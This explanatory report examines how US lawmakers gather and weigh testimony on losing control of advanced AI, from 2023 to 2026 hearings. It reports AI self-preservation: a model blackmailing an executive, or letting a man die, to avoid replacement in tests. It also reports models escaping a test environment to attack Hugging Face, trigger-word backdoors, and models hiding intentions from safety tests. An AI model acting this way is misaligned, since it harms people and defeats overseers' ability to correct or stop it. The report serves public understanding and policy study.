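# How legislators use testimony on the risk of losing control of advanced AI

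## What loss of control means and how a legislature gathers information

Loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The systems are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the people responsible are mostly the developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Members of the United States Congress have been hearing warnings about this since 2023. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that by early December 2026 they had several bills and drafts in circulation but no consensus on which ideas should become law. Few members could examine a model themselves. They get their information from witnesses, officials,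 companies and their own advisers, through channels that differ a good deal in how far anyone can check a claim afterwards.

### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a criminal uses a model to write code that locks a hospital's records. In an ordinary malfunction, nobody intends the harm, and the developer can fix the fault. For example, a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose, a doctor notices, and the developer withdraws the product and repairs it. An example of loss of control would be an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) that keeps running after its operator orders it to stop, because it has already copied itself to a server that the operator does not run.

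Loss of control overlaps with malfunction and misuse more than the examples suggest. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as one kind of malfunction. The report is a survey of the science, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) goes further and makes malfunction a necessary condition for loss of control. It divides malfunctions into misalignment, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend, and "pure malfunction", such as a software error. It also allows that misuse can trigger either kind. A thief who strips the safeguards from a stolen model may be unable to stop it either. Loss of control differs from the other risks in that attempts to correct the system fail. The difference matters for lawmaking because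 rules against misuse mainly bind users, while rules against loss of control mainly bind developers. An example of the latter is the House bill that would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.

Witnesses do not all use the same definition of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that draws on safety engineering, quotes two official ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A loss of control lasting a few hours might meet the European definition, but it would not meet the second if somebody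 could see how to end it.

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of their test environment, reached the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. The models plainly went beyond what their makers intended, but their makers may still have had the power to stop them. Two honest witnesses could therefore give opposite answers to the question "has loss of control happened?" A member who wants a useful answer has to ask which definition the witness is using.

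Researchers also describe a slower version, called passive loss of control. People hand over decisions to AI systems, because they trust them or because competitors do the same, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to intervene. A law about off switches is poorly suited to this problem because the AI systems aren't resisting human control.

### Why it is hard to testify about

A committee investigating a collapsed bridge can examine the wreckage, but the worst version of loss of control has not happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*, a guide for members and their staff, uses the scholar Kenneth Lowande's scheme, which divides the conclusions of oversight reports into findings about past events, evaluations of those events, predictions and recommendations. Testimony on an AI catastrophe is almost entirely prediction, the category where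 Congress has the least evidence to check a witness against.

Some laboratory evidence exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 recent studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. It assesses whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole capability, and produced a result that would hold outside the experiment. Its overall verdict is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the evidence and not a probability, so a senator who reads it as "unlikely" has misunderstood it.

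The evidence varied by property. Deception had the broadest support. The two available studies on self-replication had conflicting results, and the balance of evidence leaned against situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances). No study scored high on whether its result would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible research may never close this gap for the most dangerous properties. This is plausible, because proving that a model can spread across the open internet would require letting it try. Their sample also includes no systems from after mid-2025, which by their own account puts it a generation behind the frontier. The overall verdict was modest, even though either of two factors might have pushed it up. Three of the six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced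 AI, and the selection favoured influential papers, which tend to have striking results.

Other expert bodies reach similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges that current capabilities are still insufficient for a loss of control, but notes that today's systems do use their limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to tell whether and how present capabilities would develop to the point where a loss of control could occur.

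Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some call it implausible, and others think it likely enough to plan for. The probabilities that reach Congress are often not estimates of this specific risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That phrase does not single out loss of control, so a legislator who cites the figure as the probability of losing control of AI changes its meaning.

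Developers run the tests on unreleased models, keep the logs and largely decide what to publish. The best-informed witnesses therefore usually work for the companies that a law would regulate, and outsiders who doubt them have less evidence. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

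### The channels

Legislators gather information formally through hearings. A committee, in practice its chair, invites or summons witnesses, and the public can watch unless the committee votes to close the session. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings into legislative (about possible bills), oversight (about the executive branch), investigative (about suspected wrongdoing) and confirmation (about nominees). Two members are enough to take testimony in the House, and one is enough in the Senate. Witnesses have no right to cross-examine each other, so when two experts contradict each other about a risk, the disagreement goes unexamined unless a member follows up. The written record can be slow to appear. Rapallo (2026), in *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress*, marks several 2025 hearings as having no published transcript.

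The oath matters less than outsiders tend to think. Most statements to committees are unsworn, and a statute separate from perjury law makes it a crime to make a willfully false statement in a committee's investigation, sworn or not, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Neither law punishes a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong.

A roundtable is a discussion without the formal procedure of a hearing, and any member or party group can host one. House Speaker Mike Johnson proposed something similar in September 2026, when he suggested that Congress sit down with top AI executives and warned against emergency legislation. In a briefing, which is more one-sided, an official, a company or an outside expert explains something to members or staff, usually in private. The Congressional Research Service describes such informal tools as the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional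 investigations, so anyone who studies only public hearings misses most of the information Congress gathers.

Classified sessions add legal limits on who may attend. Members of Congress do not hold security clearances, because they are presumed trustworthy, but they must still have a "need to know", and the executive branch claims the final say on who has one. Their aides must obtain clearance. In September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified session for all senators on topics including the testing of frontier models. Classification covers only information that the federal government owns, produces or controls, so a developer's private test results are commercial secrets, not classified information, unless the government has obtained them. Senators at a classified session therefore learn mostly what the government has found out.

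A member can write a letter of inquiry to ask companies for what they know. Recipients are free to refuse, but many comply. Rapallo, a law professor at Georgetown, cites a two-year House investigation of drug prices that gathered 1.5 million pages of internal documents without a subpoena. A letter's force depends on whether the member can take stronger action if the recipient refuses. In 2018 Elijah Cummings, a Democrat in the minority, persuaded the Republican Mark Meadows to co-sign a request for records on migrant children whom the government had separated from their families. The administration refused, and Meadows would not support the next step.

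That next step is a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. It must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a legislative purpose, a test that courts apply generously. It can also lead to a deposition, a private interview under oath that staff may conduct without a member in the room. A person who willfully defies a subpoena risks a fine and up to a year in prison, though Congress can only refer the case to the Justice Department, which claims discretion over whether to prosecute. Committees rarely use subpoenas, partly because the possibility of one is often enough to get people to cooperate.

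The last source is scientific advice from people whose regular job is to inform Congress. The Congressional Research Service writes analyses for members and committees, and the Government Accountability Office examines federal programs at their request. Federal agencies are legally required to give the Research Service the records it requests, but this requirement doesn't cover private developers' files, so these advisers also depend largely on what companies publish or share.

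| Channel | Who starts it | Oath | Record | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Committee, through its chair | Sometimes; likelier in investigations | Official record | The public, unless the committee closes it |
| Roundtable | Any member, committee or party group | No | Only if the host keeps one | The host decides |
| Briefing | Members or staff, or whoever offers it | No | Usually private notes | The people in the room |
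| Classified session | A committee, or the executive branch at members' request | Possible at a closed hearing; not at a briefing | Restricted, if any | Members with a need to know, cleared staff |
| Letter of inquiry | Any member | No | The letter and any reply | Whomever sender or recipient shows it to |
| Subpoena | Committee vote, or the chair alone where rules allow | Yes at a deposition; sometimes at a hearing; none for documents | Transcript or documents | The committee, and the public if it releases them |
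| Standing scientific advice | Members and committees, by request | No | Written report or memorandum | The public for general reports; the requesting office for private replies |

### Who controls the channels

The majority party controls most of this process. It nearly always has more seats on every committee, and the chair, a member of that party, sets the agenda. In the House, most chairs can issue a subpoena alone after notifying or consulting the senior minority member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security committee and its investigations subcommittee can issue one without that member's consent.

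The minority party has some influence over who testifies. The rules of both chambers entitle it to a day of hearings with its own witnesses, although it cannot force them to come and the majority can schedule the day months later. Usually it settles for one witness at the main hearing. The balance of a panel on AI risk thus reflects a bargain between the parties, and readers can learn very little about how experts divide by counting the witnesses on each side. House members can also move for a subpoena during a hearing. Democrats did so in 2025 at a hearing on AI in the federal government, to summon Elon Musk over his work cutting federal agencies, and the majority had to delay proceedings until it had enough members present to defeat the motion. Such motions seldom pass, though a few have won votes from the majority.

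Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, and they can then use subpoenas to pursue questions that got no results when they asked them in letters as the minority, even if no new facts about the models have emerged. The change of party will not settle which committee should ask these questions, because AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, each with its own committees. By December 2026, lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

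### Five uses of testimony

A legislator can want several things from a witness, and new knowledge is only one of them. The examples here are invented.

- To learn: a senator asks a scientist how a model could keep running after its operator pressed stop, because she does not know.
- To put a subject on the agenda: a subcommittee chair holds the first hearing on failed shutdowns so that colleagues and reporters will start treating them as Congress's business.
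- To justify a position already held: a congressman who has opposed AI licensing for years quotes the one witness who called the danger remote.
- To build a record for a bill: a sponsor asks every witness how fast a developer could switch off its model, so that the committee's report can cite the answers.
- To hold someone to account: a member reads out an executive's promise from last year and asks why the company released the model before finishing its tests.

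Each use suits a different channel. Legislators often learn more in private, where it is easier for a witness to admit ignorance and for a member to ask a basic question. Setting an agenda requires publicity, and holding a hearing already shows that a committee thinks the subject deserves its time. A bill's sponsor needs a text to cite. Holding people accountable requires a statement that nobody can later deny, preferably one made under legal penalty for lying.

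Legislators can use information from almost any channel to justify a position they already hold, which makes influence hard to trace. Congress has no duty to base a bill on what its witnesses tell it. When a sponsor quotes a scientist in a floor speech, the transcript doesn't show whether the sponsor learned something from her or went looking for the quotation.

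## Public testimony to Congress by developers and scientists

Between May 2023 and September 2026, developers and scientists repeatedly and publicly told Congress that people might lose control of advanced AI. These witnesses seldom got to discuss the risk for long, because most sessions were about something else, such as elections or competition with China, and each member had only a few minutes to ask about whatever worried them most.

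### How a hearing runs

On 17 September 2025 a House Oversight subcommittee held a fairly typical hearing on the future of AI. The Republican majority invited the president of a consumer technology trade association and an economist from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group. The Democrats had one witness, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the official record, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), labels "Minority Witness". All three had submitted written statements beforehand, which become part of the record in full even if nobody mentions them at the hearing. The witnesses took an oath and spoke for five minutes each, timed by a light that turned yellow after four minutes and red after five.

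Members then take turns asking questions. Each usually gets five minutes in the House, and each got seven at the Senate Judiciary hearing of May 2023, with answers counted against that time. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was slow to get to the point of an answer at that hearing, Senator Chris Coons interrupted to tell him that only two and a half minutes remained. Members therefore have a reason to prefer yes-or-no questions, and a witness who dislikes a question can talk until time runs out.

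A member who runs out of time can send written questions after the hearing, known as questions for the record. This is probably the best way to get a precise technical answer, but it is slow. Four senators sent questions to Altman after the May 2023 hearing, and his replies appeared the following year in the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The replies are also easy to miss, because one report from an outside group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, fills more than 1,200 pages of the same volume.

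### May 2023: Altman, Marcus and Montgomery

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law met on 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him, then explained that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the methods behind current AI.

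Montgomery was the most reassuring. She said that AI systems "are within our control today", and she wanted Congress to regulate risky uses and leave the underlying technology alone. Marcus called the machines "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", but his examples were mostly about unreliability, such as a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. He doubted that more drastic dangers were close. He thought that artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) might be 50 years away and that no existing machine could really improve itself.

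Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman's answer included the one concrete proposal about loss of control, a set of tests that a model must pass before release. One test, for example, would check whether the model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and get out of its developer's computers. Kennedy asked him to send the details, then asked whether he would be qualified to run the new system of rules and how much money he made.

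The other senators asked mainly about harms they already knew from social media. Josh Hawley of Missouri worried that models could predict and manipulate voters. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about a crowded polling place, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn asked who would pay songwriters. Several senators asked whether AI companies would claim protection under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. These questions were reasonable in 2023, but they left little time to discuss the possibility that a developer could not stop its own model.

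Blumenthal came closest to raising the risk of losing control of AI. He read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. He asked Altman what his was. Altman said he expected better jobs to replace those that AI destroyed, and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Blumenthal then turned to the other two witnesses. Montgomery talked about retraining. Marcus also talked about jobs, but added that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. When Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. Blumenthal thanked him,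 and Hawley took over with questions about elections.

Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of "significant harm to the world" only after a rival witness prompted him. That phrase covers misuse as well as loss of control, so his answer didn't show whether he thought he might lose control of his own models. Blumenthal never asked whether Altman still believed the earlier statement, or how he imagined the disaster unfolding.

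### July 2023: Amodei, Bengio and Russell

Blumenthal's subcommittee met again on 25 July 2023. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Russell stated the problem more plainly than anyone had in May. In his opening statement, he asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities" that will eventually become more powerful than they are (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *AI Regulation*, 2023). Testimony about jobs or deepfakes doesn't answer that question. It also sets a demanding test, because safeguards would have to work on all future models as well as this year's.

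Amodei (2023) treated control as an engineering problem in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He said Anthropic develops techniques to make AI systems "safer and more controllable" and uses them in its own products. One of these was constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles. A company can make its models steadily more controllable and still be unable to control a system that outsmarts it.

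Extreme risks took up a good share of this hearing, but the senators' offices publicized other topics. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, begins its account of his questions with threats to elections. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, highlights his questions on Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and companies moving jobs abroad. Press releases show what members expected voters to care about, but they are a poor guide to what members learned from the testimony.

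### What Altman asked for in 2023 and in 2025

Besides testing, Altman asked in May 2023 for a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses, and for independent auditors to check that developers met its standards. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching AGI, not for the models then available. He proposed lighter rules for small companies, academic researchers and open-source developers. He also thought the United States could lead in setting international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them.

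Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman testified before a different committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas. The hearing was on strengthening American computing and innovation (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025). Altman sat beside executives from Microsoft, the chip supplier AMD and the computing power supplier CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that all four urged a hands-off approach, and calls this a "notable shift in posture" for some of them, including Altman. Fortune (2025) also contrasted the session with his earlier call for a licensing agency. It said the hearing was about beating China and gave Altman an ideal occasion to promote the overseas expansion of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data center project.

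Altman's testimony may have been self-interested in 2023 as well as in 2025, because his 2023 licensing plan could also have benefited OpenAI. The strictest rules would have applied to a handful of leading developers, and a license that is hard to get can protect the companies that already have one. When Cory Booker asked him at the 2023 hearing about the concentration of power in a few firms, Altman replied that having fewer companies at the frontier also makes them easier to watch.

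Between the two appearances, he changed what he asked Congress to do, but he may not have changed his mind about the danger. Someone can think a technology might go badly wrong and still consider a licensing agency the wrong remedy. To find out, a senator would have to ask him whether he still supported each of the 2023 proposals.

### June 2025: China and automated AI research

The House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party met on 25 June 2025 to discuss why American AI must lead. Loss of control came up more often there than in May 2023, and members asked about it in more detail. Much of this was due to two of the three witnesses, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official now at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The third, Thomas Mahnken, runs a defense think tank.

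Clark expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, and compared it to a country of geniuses in a data center. He distinguished misuse from the risk that systems act in ways their creators do not intend, and illustrated the second with an experiment. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this behavior in the real world.

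Beall told the committee that the United States was racing China for economic and military advantage and was also in a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He described the second race as "humanity against time" because the makers of superintelligence might lose control of it. He wanted a classified government program to measure that risk, and narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Mahnken was more worried about hesitation. He thought the United States could lose either by slowing down out of fear or by letting China steal its work.

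Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he said he understood that AI would soon do its own research and in effect write its own rules, sometimes in ways people could not control. He asked how the United States could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark replied that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its own successor. This is a good argument because people can watch for a rare fault in a product they build themselves, but if the faulty system builds the next model, the fault may carry over with fewer people in a position to notice.

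Moran also asked which red line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said it was a system that can build its own successors. That line applies to every developer, and American companies were ahead, according to the committee chairman. Moran agreed that the line was critical and repeated that the country had to win the race. He did not say what should happen if an American company reached the line first.

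Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. She had already used her five minutes, so she asked for written answers. The transcript has only a placeholder where those answers should appear.

Three months later, at the House Oversight hearing of September 2025, Samuel Hammond, the economist from the Foundation for American Innovation, cited Clark's forecast when he told members how soon transformative AI might arrive. He also cited METR, a research organization that estimates how long a task AI agents can manage, measured by the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5 could handle tasks of about two hours and 17 minutes, and that length was doubling every four to seven months. Two more doublings would cover a full working day. Hammond expected a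 large jump in capability from AI that helps build its successors, though he said shortages of computing power, data or energy might hold it back. Because Hammond was citing Clark, a member who attended both hearings might mistake one forecast for two independent ones.

### Skeptics and other priorities

On 3 March 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee led by Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026), an unsigned account by a political data service, describes four witnesses, three of them from industry. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 800,000 Americans each year and that AI tools were already catching torn aortas.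 Brittany Ng of Siemens said that AI had halved machine downtime in factories, and she asked lawmakers to distinguish industrial AI from consumer AI in any rules they wrote. Damion Shelton of Agility Robotics warned about security holes in Chinese humanoid robots. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution complained that the government had fallen short of its own goal of doubling funds for AI research.

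This testimony bears only indirectly on loss of control. If diagnostic software saves lives, a law that delays all AI to contain frontier models will lead to some deaths, and Congress should take them into account. Ng's distinction is useful for the same reason, since a program that spots worn bearings is not the kind of system that Russell or Beall had in mind. Budd asked all four witnesses whether better access to government data would help them, but in Legis1's account nobody argued that developers can reliably control their most capable models. A senator could therefore accept everything the witnesses said and still be as worried about frontier models as before.

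At a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the AI race might amount to "engineering our own destruction". Anthropic had recently restricted access to Mythos, a model that it said could get past conventional cybersecurity, and several members were uneasy. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said he did not think AI would kill us. He also said the government should seriously fund safety research because "we need to know a lot more about how the models work". Clark, an AI developer, had asked for federal money to test models ten months earlier, so witnesses who disagree about the danger can still support the same budget item.

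The AP described a discussion in which nearly every member had a different worry, from chatbots that handle sensitive government data to AI-made pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. A system that overrules the people responsible for it is close to the definition of loss of control, though McGuire didn't use that term. His concern was closer to it than most of what members asked about at the formal hearings.

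### Two sessions on rogue AI in 2026

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont hosted a panel on the control problem. It was probably not a formal hearing, because Sanders sat with the minority. Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), an AI-written summary that warns it may contain errors, names only one speaker, the AI researcher David Krueger. According to the summary, Krueger said the danger came from agents that pursue goals over long periods without supervision, not from chatbots. He also said researchers did not know how to make a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, or how to tell when they had failed. The second problem is worse for a legislature, because a law that requires developers to fix a misaligned model depends on someone being able to detect the misalignment.

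On 30 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hawley chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on rogue AI. LaCasse writes in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the witnesses mostly agreed that frontier systems would outgrow their developers' ability to control them, even inside test environments.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, said that AI now wrote almost all the code at the leading companies. A committee could check this by asking the companies for their records. He also expected future swarms of agents to be hundreds of times larger than the thousand or so involved in the attack. That forecast doesn't follow from his first claim, since the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how many agents a company will run at once. Kokotajlo wanted Congress to make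 developers disclose their incident logs and how much computing power they devote to alignment and control research.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said that models were getting better at recognizing safety tests and would try to hide their intentions during them. The review of laboratory evidence by Uuk and colleagues had leaned toward the opposite conclusion about situational awareness, but it covered studies only up to mid-2025. The models may have changed since then, or the experts may disagree, and a senator would need to ask which. Hobbhahn proposed "embedded evaluations", in which independent researchers get the same access as employees while a model is still in development. This would help because developers hold most of the evidence, but the researchers would need some protection from the company hosting them.

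Hawley was unsure about the risk of human extinction but much more certain about the risk of hacking. He complained that AI executives call their product out of control and then deny responsibility for it, and that they say they would love regulation as long as they can write it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested letting victims sue developers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, and making developers pay for serious injuries and deaths regardless of fault. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, were already planning a liability bill. Courts can apply liability without first settling what a model "intended", but it takes effect after the harm, so it offers the least protection against an irreversible loss of control.

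### What questioning can settle

Legislators can use open testimony to get witnesses to commit themselves. In June 2025 Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether independent checks should be compulsory for high-risk AI. Clark thought it was too early, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests. Khanna asked when that needed to happen, and Clark said ideally within a year. That year ended in June 2026, so any member can now ask Anthropic whether the tests exist and whether it is still too early to require the checks.

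Questioning can also quickly show legislators where witnesses disagree, though it may not show who is right. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether attention to safety might make the United States lose the race. Clark said he saw no tradeoff and compared safety features to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" to the same question.

The commitments can be less firm than they look, though. At the May 2023 hearing, Lindsey Graham pressed IBM's Montgomery on whether a new agency should regulate AI, and she said, "I don't think so." Later that morning, Booker asked whether she could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor the technology, and she answered, "Oh, absolutely," so either senator could quote IBM in support of his own position.

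Technical claims fare worst, as an exchange between Clark and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, shows. Dunn began with the blackmail experiment, in which, as he understood it, Claude had resisted shutdown despite clear instructions and had used damaging information against its chief engineer without checking that it was true. He asked whether he should be worried, and if not, why not.

Clark said he shouldn't be, because AI companies do this kind of research and publish it, increasingly together with the government. That is a reason to expect a warning, but not to think that anyone can fix the fault. Dunn did not ask whether Anthropic had fixed it.

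Dunn asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said that Anthropic's own research had shown how to plant hidden behavior that a trigger word sets off, and that one of his teams would need about a month to check a single model for it. This undercut Clark's first answer, since published tests are less reassuring if a model can pass them and still misbehave. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better. He then asked Mahnken about strategic mistakes that Congress might make.

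Two members of Congress questioned Clark, a developer, about his own experiment, but neither asked how often the AI resorted to blackmail. One was Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, who had asked about a second Anthropic experiment, in which an AI could let a man die to avoid being replaced. Clark started to explain that these situations were extreme and artificial. Krishnamoorthi interrupted, "So the answer is yes", and Clark said, "Correct."

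No one established what the model in the blackmail test was trying to do. Clark said Claude learned from emails that it would be replaced. The speakers at Sanders's panel described what sounds like the same experiment or a similar one, but in their account the AI had orders to stay active until a set time. The difference matters because a model that blackmails someone to carry out its orders is following instructions with terrible judgment, while one that does so without such orders seems to be protecting itself. A member could find out which it was by asking Anthropic, in a question for the record, for the exact instructions it gave the model.

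## Testimony by former employees and public-interest groups

A committee that wants to hear about a developer from someone the company doesn't employ can call a former employee, who has seen the company from the inside, or a public-interest witness, who speaks for a cause or an affected group. Neither can fully replace a witness from the company, because a former employee's knowledge gradually becomes outdated and advocacy groups seldom get access to unreleased models.

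### What each group can know

Former employees can describe things outsiders rarely see, such as how carefully engineers read code before they use it, or what managers did with a safety proposal. They usually know one team well and the rest of the company by hearsay. A confidentiality agreement may keep them from giving details, leaving legislators with a general accusation that is hard to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, who testified to the Senate in September 2026, left OpenAI in 2024, so he never worked with the models that attacked Hugging Face.

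Public-interest groups can bring in people whom an AI system has harmed, and they can analyze a bill without a product to protect. *Hearing Report* (Gonzalez, 2026) records that a New York State Senate committee hearing on high-risk uses of AI in January 2026 had separate panels for unions, industry, companies that use AI, academics, advocates and community representatives. A tenant or a nurse can tell a committee what happened after a program made a bad decision, but not whether an unreleased model would shut down when instructed.

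### Coxon's resignation and the reaction in Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". International Business Times Australia reported in *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* that the thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours.

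In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. He said people at Anthropic had taken it in, but wanted to develop advanced AI first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that he thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could safely build AI that surpasses people unless governments intervened or all the companies slowed down.

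Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making models pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, but said that current models posed relatively little risk. His support deserves more weight than the number of views because he works on the problem and was admitting his own employer's failure.

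Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes them as mostly Democrats who still had only "concepts of a plan". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch". Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee. Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November election.

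The reaction also drew in lawmakers who rarely take a strong position on AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). But much of what they proposed predated Coxon's warning. Six House members from both parties had proposed mandatory security audits in July, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that month that he had been working on his own bill "for quite a while". Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for the kill-switch bill. The warning gave the sponsors an occasion to push ideas they already had, and it may have won them support from some colleagues.

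One senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee because its staff could learn about AI so that the lawmaker's own staff wouldn't have to.

### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October 2026

Four weeks after he resigned, Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council. All 51 members sat together as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* reports that the hearing lasted nearly ten hours, so members had far more time for each subject than a congressional panel allows. Coxon came voluntarily. The Council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, and both testified remotely. A subpoena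 can help a former employee who is willing to talk, because confidentiality agreements usually exempt legally compelled testimony.

Coxon's most useful testimony was about ordinary work. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports him saying that he spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself, that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". A legislature with subpoena power could test the claim about checking by requesting records of who reviewed which changes. Company records could not confirm his prediction that, on the current path, humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, possibly ending in extinction.

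He went further and said that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system. Taken literally, this is too strong, because developers correct and withdraw models all the time. In another passage, quoted by OhmyNews, he made a claim that is easier to defend, that "we don't fully control" systems that companies grow rather than build.

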